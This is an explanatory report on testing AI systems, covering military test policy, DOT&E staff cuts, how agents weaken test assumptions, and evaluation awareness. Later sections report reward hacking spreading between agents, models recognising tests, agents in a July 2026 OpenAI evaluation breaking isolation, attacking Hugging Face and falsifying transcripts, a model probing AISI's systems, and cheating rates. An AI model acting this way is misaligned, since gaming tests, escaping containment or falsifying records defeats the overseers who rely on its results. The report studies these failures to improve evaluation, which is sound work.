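The department's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing has a similar gap, leaving the emerging issues of generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. In it, the department advises testers to join projects early, help write testable requirements, use formal methods alongside physical tests, and inform the plan for how soldiers will use the system. The Department of Defense (2025) added a separate guidebook for autonomous systems that September.

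The guidebook also acknowledges that rapid changes to a system and the unpredictability of learned models make it harder to generalize from particular tests. The Department of Defense office responsible for the guidebook explains why on its website: testers can cover a system with very many possible states only if they can describe its performance well enough to estimate what happens between and beyond the tested points. Aerodynamic theory supports such estimates for an aircraft wing. If engineers measure the lift at 300 and 400 km/h, they can calculate it at 350. Machine learning has no comparable theory, so a drone that recognises vehicles in light rain and in heavy rain could still fail in moderate rain.

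Operational testing runs some of the tests in conditions closer to those that matter, so testers have less to extrapolate. It doesn't supply the missing theory, so they must still extrapolate by judgement, and the method depends heavily on having enough testers with the right expertise.

### Cuts at the independent test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff from 126 positions, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

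The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the effects of the cut in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures by area add up to 89 positions before the cut, fewer than the 126, but to the same 30 afterwards. By January 2026 the total had risen to 45, though unevenly. Cyber assessment was back to 9 of its original 10 positions, while land warfare had 5 of its original 19.

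The number of weapon programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. Even with the shorter list, GAO's figures imply about 3.8 programs for each civilian position in January 2026, compared with 3.0 before the staff cut.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The department also halted the office's work with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded research centre, as CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* describes. According to GAO, a stoppage on a support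 contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Staff also worried that the services might avoid some operational tests by using a fast-track route that lets programs bypass some of the usual steps in buying weapons. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of such programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

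This is good evidence that the office can do less, but not yet that weapons are worse. The staff who made the predictions about hidden faults had lost colleagues and had an interest in the office's size, although they also knew its work best. GAO's summary of its findings includes no weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Such a case could take years to appear, and a smaller office would be less likely to document it.

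Outsiders will also find it harder to check operational testing. In August 2026 DOT&E withdrew its annual reports from public view, including some that had been available for years, and readers now needed a government access card to see them. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). On August 17 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the website although the links had gone, and published its own links to them.

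The security argument has some merit, because AI can combine scattered details from many reports faster than human analysts can. But withdrawing old reports does little if adversaries already have copies, and the testing office could publish shorter versions of new reports that omit the sensitive details. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected to both the cuts and the withdrawal in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Defense News notes that the law requires the testing office to publish online the annual reports it sends to Congress.

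### Speed as a military requirement

In its AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) tells its leaders that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The department wants to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. One project is to give leading models to all three million of its military and civilian personnel.

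The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" inhibit rapid fielding. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. Federal law requires operational tests of major weapons before full production, so the board cannot waive those. A departmental manual requires the independent dataset and the monitoring plan, and the board could probably waive them where no law requires them. The memorandum does not name any test to drop.

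A 30-day limit leaves little time for the tests described above. If the bridge authority had to put a new crack detector into service within 30 days of its release, a month of field trials would leave no time to analyse the results or fix a fault. Testers could save time by reusing scenarios and trained users from earlier trials and testing only the differences between versions, but nobody can reliably tell from the outside which behaviours have changed in a new language model.

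The department's argument deserves a serious answer because soldiers who wait for a better system have to keep using a worse one, and an enemy may not wait. Commercial models also improve so quickly that a thoroughly tested model may make more mistakes than its untested successor. The strategy calls for continuous experiments in which operators use AI systems and give feedback "within days not years". If these experiments involve suitable users and staff record the results honestly, they could provide much of the same information as an operational test, from more people.

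Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often tests find serious faults. Suppose a new system would save two lives a month, so delaying it for a three-month test would lose six lives. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the system has a hidden fault that would kill 100 people before anyone noticed, and that the test has an 80% chance of finding it. On average the test would save $0.1\times0.8\times100=8$ lives, which justifies the delay. If the chance of a hidden fault were 5%, the test would save only four lives, which would not justify it. Past test reports are among the best evidence for estimating that chance, and the department has just made them harder to obtain.

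Critics also dispute that testing makes programs slow. A defence official told CNN (2025) that finding problems early is cheaper and faster. DOT&E similarly argues for combining developmental and operational tests, since defects cost less to fix while a design can still change. It wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between manufacturer, developmental and operational tests. That could involve real users sooner, but testers would lose some of their independence if the manufacturer's data replaced independent results instead of adding to them.

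Testing can slow the adoption of AI, but it can also speed it up by building trust. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes the department's earlier reasoning that troops adopt AI faster when they have grounds to rely on it. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO recommended that the department's AI office clarify who is responsible for resolving questions about responsible use and address a shortage of suitable staff.

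Field experiments are a good substitute for a formal test when mistakes are visible and easy to reverse. A clerk who asks a language model to draft a letter can read the draft and correct it. But an analyst who relies on a model to search thousands of images for vehicles will see the false alarms and not the vehicles it missed, so the analyst may rate the model favourably even if it misses half of them. The strategy calls for measuring success by usage and by effect on missions. High usage would not reveal the missed vehicles, and their effect on a mission might become clear only in combat.

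## Stability and test awareness: systems that change or recognise a test

Even a realistic operational test depends on the assumptions that the system in service is the one the testers examined and that testing it does not alter its behaviour. These assumptions are usually safe for an aircraft wing but doubtful for AI agents, which can remember earlier work, choose their own tools and sometimes tell a test from real use.

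### Eight assumptions about the system under test

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly American, British or from NATO, on testing military AI and autonomous systems, and extracted 240 test practices. They worked out which assumptions about the system under test each practice relies on, and found eight in total. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How agents weaken it |
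|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort the system's behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents put together new sequences of actions |
| Known inputs | They can say in advance what the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Fixed connections | The set of tools and databases stays the same | The set can grow after the tests |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
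| Evidence currency | A result holds until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without any declared change |
| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed | Agents set themselves subgoals and reorder priorities |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole as it did alone | An agent's inputs are now other agents' outputs |
| Supervision | An operator can understand the system and step in | Agents may act too fast, or in too many places, to follow |

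Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from public descriptions of the methods and of agents, and ran no experiments. Classified programmes, or experienced testers with unwritten habits, may already deal with some of the problems. The table therefore shows where a test result might fail to carry over, but not how often it does.

### Repeatability over many steps

Trials are repeatable if each has the same probabilities and none affects another. Rolls of a die are repeatable in this sense, even though the results differ. Testers need repeatability to calculate a margin of error. If an agent keeps notes from one trial to the next, its trials are not repeatable, because the second starts from a different state. Testers can restore the original memory before each trial, but the results then describe only an agent with that memory.

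Variation also builds up within a trial. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of 20 clean steps in a row is

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

For 95% of runs to be clean, each step would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent, and this can greatly change the share of runs that succeed. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, about 60% of runs end well. If all the errors fall in one run out of every 20, 95% of runs are clean, although each step still fails 5% of the time. A success rate for single steps therefore does not determine how often the agent completes the task, so testers have to run the whole task many times.

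Successful runs can differ too. With two acceptable choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million acceptable routes. Some other routes reach the right answer but include an unsafe action, such as deleting a file without permission. A tester who checks only the answer will miss the unsafe action.

### Evidence currency: an agent that takes notes

In one scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of its surroundings, using radar, aircraft and underwater sensors. When one watch of officers relieves another, the agent carries over the picture along with its own inferences, without marking them as inferences. If it guessed that a faint sonar contact was a fishing boat, the officers a few watches later may not know that nobody ever saw the boat.

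The stored inferences influence what the agent does next, and they did not exist when the testers examined the agent. But the software version has not changed, so no rule requires a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the old results valid, but the navy would lose the continuity it wanted the agent for.

Experiments provide evidence that an agent's history can matter this much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking, which researchers often call cheating, means passing a task's automated check without doing the task as intended. Some agents first saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, while others saw an empty record. All then got a new problem with no record of teammates' work. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem,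 compared with 32% of the others.

### Composability: agents in teams

After testing the parts of a conventional system, engineers can usually limit later tests to the connections between them, because a specification defines what passes through each connection. AI agents communicate through messages that one agent writes while the system is running and another interprets. Nobody specified these messages in advance, so testers could not have tried them.

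In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Having an AI reviewer reject a cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents who saw a rejected cheat then cheated themselves. The exact rates probably depend on the tasks, which offered an opportunity to cheat, but the large differences between groups are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can badly understate how often they cheat together.

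Models that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, while each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. They recommend reassessing the safety of the whole team whenever an agent joins or the team's structure changes.

### Keeping test results current

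The basic remedy is version control. Developers record the exact model, instructions, tools and settings behind each test result, and retest when any of these change. For an agent with memory, the record would have to include the memory, which may change every day. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the tested system and periodically giving it a sample of the live inputs. If the working agent's behaviour increasingly differs from the copy's, the working agent has changed, though not necessarily for the worse.

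Monitoring for drift means watching for gradual changes in the incoming data or in the system's behaviour. This requires knowing how much the behaviour normally varies. If an agent completes 40 of 50 sample tasks in one month and 33 of 50 in the next, the drop of 14 percentage points is only 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With 200 tasks a month and the same success rates, the drop would be 3.2 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Somebody also has to judge whether each task succeeded, so monitoring needs an oracle, just as testing does.

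An expiry date on test results protects against changes that the monitors miss. The organisation decides in advance when a result stops counting, for instance after six months or after the agent gains a new tool, and makes a named person responsible for renewing it. No formula gives the right period, so the organisation has to weigh the effort of retesting unchanged systems against the risk of relying on old results.

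Retesting after every change is slow, and for a medical device a change may also require a new application to the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for some changes ahead of time, through a predetermined change control plan. Suppose a company sells software that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, and expects to support a new camera later. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the process is roughly as follows:

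1. The company describes the planned change in its application for the device. Here it would retrain the model on photographs from the new camera, leaving the device's intended use the same.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting the data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. The protocol sets the pass marks before anybody has seen the results.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the change, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.
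4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. When the new camera arrives, the company follows the protocol. If the retrained model reaches the pass marks, the company documents the change and releases the update without a new application.
6. If the model falls short, the company does not release it. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

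This works well for a change that the company can describe and test separately. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a new version of a general-purpose language model, which may behave differently in many ways that nobody listed. A plan for updates also doesn't cover an agent whose memory changes between updates.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

An unchanged system may still behave differently in service than under test if it can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The independent test data that US defence rules require can stop developers from training on the test questions, but a model might still recognise them as a test.

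The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. The model's score for each transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

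Across 12 models, the AUC for telling tests from real use ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest tested model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found AUCs of up to 83% overall and 95% for agent tasks, but it used different transcripts, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

The result depends on the wording of the questions. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work. Its answers pointed to a test at most 5% of the time when the question was about the motive behind the task, but over 89% of the time when it was about where the transcripts came from. The style of the transcripts also affects the result. In one experiment, each of the six models judged transcripts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to be, on average, the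 most like real use. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Another method is to measure how often a model's written reasoning includes remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Developers usually report this rate. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that it rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate is a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because a model may do so without writing anything about it.

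Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look for awareness there. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Let $a(x)$ be the list of numbers that represents prompt $x$ at one layer of the network. The average difference within the pairs gives a direction:

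$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\bigl(a(x_i^{\text{real}})-a(x_i^{\text{test}})\bigr)$$

The researchers then measured how far the numbers for new prompts pointed along $v$. At the best layer, this score separated test questions from real conversations with an AUC above 70% in all six open models they studied. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of test awareness, and the score barely predicted which answers showed it. The correlation stayed below 0.19, about what a random direction would give for most of the models. If a model rarely mentions being tested, that is therefore poor evidence that it cannot tell a test from real use.

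*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, similarly concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

### How awareness could distort a result

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of situations, but never when it suspects a test. It suspects a test with probability $r$ during real tests and $f$ during ordinary use. Testers will measure a rate of $m(1-r)$, while users experience $m(1-f)$. The true rate is higher than the measured one by a factor of

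$$\frac{1-f}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is 80% and $f$ is 20%, the test understates the problem by a factor of four. If $r$ is 99% and $f$ is 1%, the factor is 99. The test can also overstate the problem, because a model may behave worse in a simulation where its actions seem to have no consequences.

Test awareness matters only if it changes how models behave, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and a later one on open reasoning models that found small effects at most. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic weakened the internal signs of awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to take harmful actions in tests designed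 to elicit them. The effect probably differs between models, so finding little effect in one does not show that another is unaffected.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested.

### The OpenAI evaluation of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

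The test failed to contain or measure the agents. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, so no legitimate attempt could succeed. Agents that share discoveries are not independent trials, so their scores don't show what one agent can do alone. The records also became less reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

The agents recognised that they were in a test but were wrong about some of the scoring. They put great effort into satisfying a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented. Forkast, a trade publication, describes a similar mistake in an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had tested the model for deliberate underperformance. The model tried to game the test, but in about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong about what the test measured.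 Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model that recognises a test will show its best behaviour.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine and could redact confidential material. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

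*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a smaller incident at the institute. A model working on another accidentally impossible task tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert, but did no damage. Checking that every task has a solution would be an easy precaution, though models also cheat on tasks they could solve.

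### Cheating rates

Cheating inflates scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks and audited every run. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Detailed prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions.

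Asking models whether they cheated does not work well. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, and when questioned afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half the cases. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the behaviour either.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The table includes three models' figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

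| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its attempts to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. If so, developers could reduce cheating by changing how they train models.

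The low rates need more careful interpretation because each is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%, but it would be a serious problem for a company whose work resembles that scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder to train models on them, but the published rates do not show whether the best-scoring models recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

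Cheating is also hard to detect, and both human reviewers and AI monitors miss some of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into its tasks so that a program can reliably record when an agent takes one. The count covers only these planted shortcuts, and agents may find others.

### Would realistic tests or internal states help?

A model that could not distinguish a test from real use could not treat them differently. For a system that only makes predictions, evaluators can make the two nearly indistinguishable. For example, the silent test of the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham had the same inputs as real use. An agent is harder to test this way because it acts. If evaluators block its actions, later events will not reflect them, and if they allow the actions, the agent can cause real harm.

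Simulated users are one substitute, but Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own, so that the user's side is authentic. However, when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages in this way, models' judgements about whether the result was a test still depended on which model had written the original.

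Realistic testing is hardest for the most dangerous behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. None gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. For some properties, such evidence may be impossible to obtain responsibly. No careful researcher would let a model copy itself across the real internet to test this ability.

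Evaluators can also try to suppress a model's awareness of a test instead of improving the disguise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what the right answer was because they had trained the difference in. Nobody knows how an ordinary model would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested.

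Adjusting activations can also damage a model. One model that Heidari and colleagues studied returned empty answers at some adjustment strengths. A change in behaviour may therefore come from the damage rather than the loss of test awareness. Outside evaluators also usually cannot access the internal states of commercial models.

The method is still useful for checking how fragile a result is. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests normally and in 6% when evaluators suppress its awareness of being tested, they should report both figures, although neither is necessarily the rate in service. If both figures are 1%, awareness is a less likely explanation for the good result, provided the suppression worked. Richard and colleagues argue that evidence can still support narrower claims about agents, but that some of it has to come from monitoring after deployment.

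## Why deployment runs ahead of the theory

Companies release AI systems although nobody can specify, prove or predict much of what those systems will do. One explanation is an argument with four premises:

1. Developers get capabilities from training, so they can build a working system without a design that anyone could analyse.
2. They replace models faster than testers can complete thorough tests.
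3. A developer keeps most of the gain from a release, but would share the benefits of better testing theory with its competitors.
4. Outside researchers, who might develop the theory instead, lack access to the systems and data.

### Capability without a design

In conventional engineering, much of the evidence for safety comes from the design work. According to the National Academies, safety engineers list the harms a system could cause and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They then set a target for each subsystem to keep the total risk tolerable, and analyse the design to see whether it meets those targets. They have little to analyse in a learned component. In a survey for the Institute for Defense Analyses, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) compared the output of such a component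 to a hunch.

This premise is mostly true, though engineers can prove some properties of small networks, and nobody fully understands the largest conventional programs either. Training also removes a constraint that slowed deployment. A company that programs a behaviour step by step has to work out part of the theory before it has a product, but a company can train a model without doing so.

### The pace of releases

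Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. At 20 business days each, one team testing Google's four models in turn would need 16 weeks.

Evaluators often get little time to test a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious faults but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer testing may delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

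The rapid release of new models explains why test results are limited and soon out of date, but not why the theory is missing. A theory of how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs would apply to new models as well as current ones, and a quick series of related models would give researchers more cases to study.

The pace of deployment is also partly a choice. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the forum writer annawang (2026) proposes a fixed minimum test period before a developer may use a new model even internally. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some faults, such as those that depend on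 an agent's memory, take longer to appear.

Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for its own AI research, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) forecast that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by about one, because research would continue with a slightly older AI model. The forecast is speculative, but waits of this length would probably give developers time for better tests but not for much new theory.

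### Who pays for the theory

Suppose a better theory of testing would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of five competing developers $40 million. Together they would come out $100 million ahead, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $60 million, so it is possible that none of them will pay for it.

Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety. He argues that developers could gain time for safety work without losing commercial advantage if they slowed down together, which implies that a developer slowing down alone would lose some of it.

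Amodei (2026) offers a counterargument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he writes, and when they gave this reason to the companies they had turned down, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The evidence is one executive's experience of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that outsiders can see. It is weaker for testing theory, because a recruit can easily find out whether a company admits outside evaluators but can hardly find out whether its coverage scores predict failures.

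Governments often pay for research when its benefits are widely shared. The US defence research agency DARPA has funded programmes on explaining AI decisions and on verifying systems that learn. The National Academies want a much larger national effort for AI in physical systems, modelled on the 2000s effort that helped engineers combine computing with machinery.

### Access for outsiders

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens, and may let evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them see all of the model's internal states. Evaluators with only black-box access depend on finding the right prompts, so they can miss a dangerous ability.

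Developers also largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Information about how a system performs in practice belongs to the organisations that use it, and often nobody collects that information.

Access has recently widened. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers advance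 faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take the conclusions partly on trust, and other researchers cannot build on the redacted evidence.

Limited access is a good explanation for why independent evidence is weak, but it only partly explains why the theory is missing. Developers have always had full access to their own models, and they lack the theory too. Outsiders can study open models, and the small transformers that the best verifiers fail to verify are public.

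The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Training allows developers to release a system without a theory of it, and competition makes doing so profitable. Fast releases and restricted access mainly weaken the tests that might have compensated for the missing theory.

### Two engineering traditions

The National Academies add a cultural explanation. Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers rarely work together, and their methods differ. The researchers usually take a dataset as given and try to lower the average error on it, while safety engineers ask how often each kind of error will occur and how much harm it will do.

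One item in the Academies' research agenda would combine the two approaches. Benchmark designers would divide a task into scenarios and state the harm an error could cause in each. Let $p_s$ be the probability of scenario $s$, $e_s$ the model's error rate in it, and $h_s$ the harm per error. The model would have to keep the risk below a tolerance $\tau$ for every plausible mix of scenarios, $P$:

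$$\max_{p\in P}\ \sum_s p_s\,e_s\,h_s\le\tau$$

Suppose the crack detector misses 2% of cracks on dry steel and 20% on wet steel, each miss counts as one unit of harm, and the tolerance is 0.05. If 5% of the cracks are on wet steel, the risk is 0.029 and the detector passes. If half are on wet steel, as might happen in a rainy season, the risk is 0.11 and it fails. But a model trained for the worst mix may do poorly in ordinary weather.

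The agenda lists ten research gaps, several of which concern uncertainty. Given a photograph of an animal, a program can already produce a short list of species that includes the right one 99% of the time, provided new photographs resemble those used to calibrate it. But there is no general method for producing such guarantees for more complex predictions, such as the future paths of all the vehicles around a car. The Academies also describe the evaluation of complete systems in their real surroundings as largely "a green field".

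Many of these gaps already appeared in the 2018 survey by Haugh and colleagues. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Gap | 2018 survey | 2025 agenda | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving properties | Feasible only for fairly small systems | Far behind current vision models; infeasible for foundation models | Much narrower for ordinary code, slightly narrower for neural networks |
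| Explaining decisions | Research starting | Methods exist but take too much labour | Somewhat narrower |
| Searching for failures | Receiving more attention | Not a separate item | Narrower; red teaming is now common |
| Checking training data | Research "just beginning" | Tools needed to specify and collect data | Little change |
| Changes after release | Testers need to predict what a system may become | Methods needed for a system's whole life | Wider, because agents keep memories |

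Proofs about ordinary code have advanced most. Haugh and colleagues noted that any change to a program could invalidate its proofs, but AI that writes proofs should also reduce this problem, since it can redo them after each change. Training data has remained a problem. The 2018 survey mentions an image system that learned to tell American from Russian military equipment by the brightness of the picture, and the 2025 agenda still calls for practical ways to detect such shortcuts.

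The comparison is rough because the earlier survey covered military autonomous systems and the later one covered machine learning in physical systems such as cars. AI systems have advanced along with the theory, and neither list includes systems that can recognise when they are being tested, which is now one of the harder problems.

### Steam boilers and drug trials

The strongest objection is that people have often used inventions safely before they had a theory of them. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but researchers did not discover how it works until 1971. On this view, AI developers could manage without theory, as medicine and engineering did.

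Steam boilers are a poor example of safe use. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, decades after steamboats had become common. Engineers did have some theory. For a boiler of radius $r$ with walls of thickness $t$, the pressure $p$ produces a stress in the wall of about

$$\sigma=\frac{p\,r}{t}$$

They knew much less about how rust, heat and poor riveting weakened the metal, and they gradually found substitutes for that knowledge.

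One was a safety margin. A boiler built to withstand five times its working pressure will hold even after it has lost three quarters of its strength. This works because a thicker wall is reliably stronger. A neural network has nothing comparable that engineers can increase to make all its answers safer. They can put margins around the network, for example by making a driverless car keep a longer distance than it seems to need, but nobody knows how to add a margin to a chatbot's medical advice.

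Inspectors tested a boiler by filling it with cold water and raising the pressure above its working level. Water stores little energy when compressed, so a weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding. The test loaded the whole wall at once, whereas a test of a neural network covers one input.

Boiler explosions were also impossible to overlook, so insurers could count them and refuse to cover dangerous boilers, and each disaster added pressure for stricter rules. Crashes of driverless cars are visible in the same way, which is why Waymo's record is informative. Other AI failures, such as a missed crack or a bad summary, may never be noticed.

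Medicine has a better substitute for theory, the randomised trial, which can show that a drug helps even if nobody knows how it works. In a trial that Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1948, doctors randomly assigned tuberculosis patients to the drug streptomycin with bed rest or to bed rest alone. Random assignment makes the groups similar apart from the treatment, so any large difference in results is probably due to the drug. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 others.

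AI researchers can run such trials too, as in the study of 1,298 people using chatbots. But a developer may replace its model before a trial ends, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. Each drug trial also tests a particular use, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all.

Trials have limits even for drugs. The tuberculosis bacteria became resistant to streptomycin, and after five years 32 of the treated patients and 35 of the others had died. Trials can also miss harms that nobody looks for. Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children before they withdrew it.

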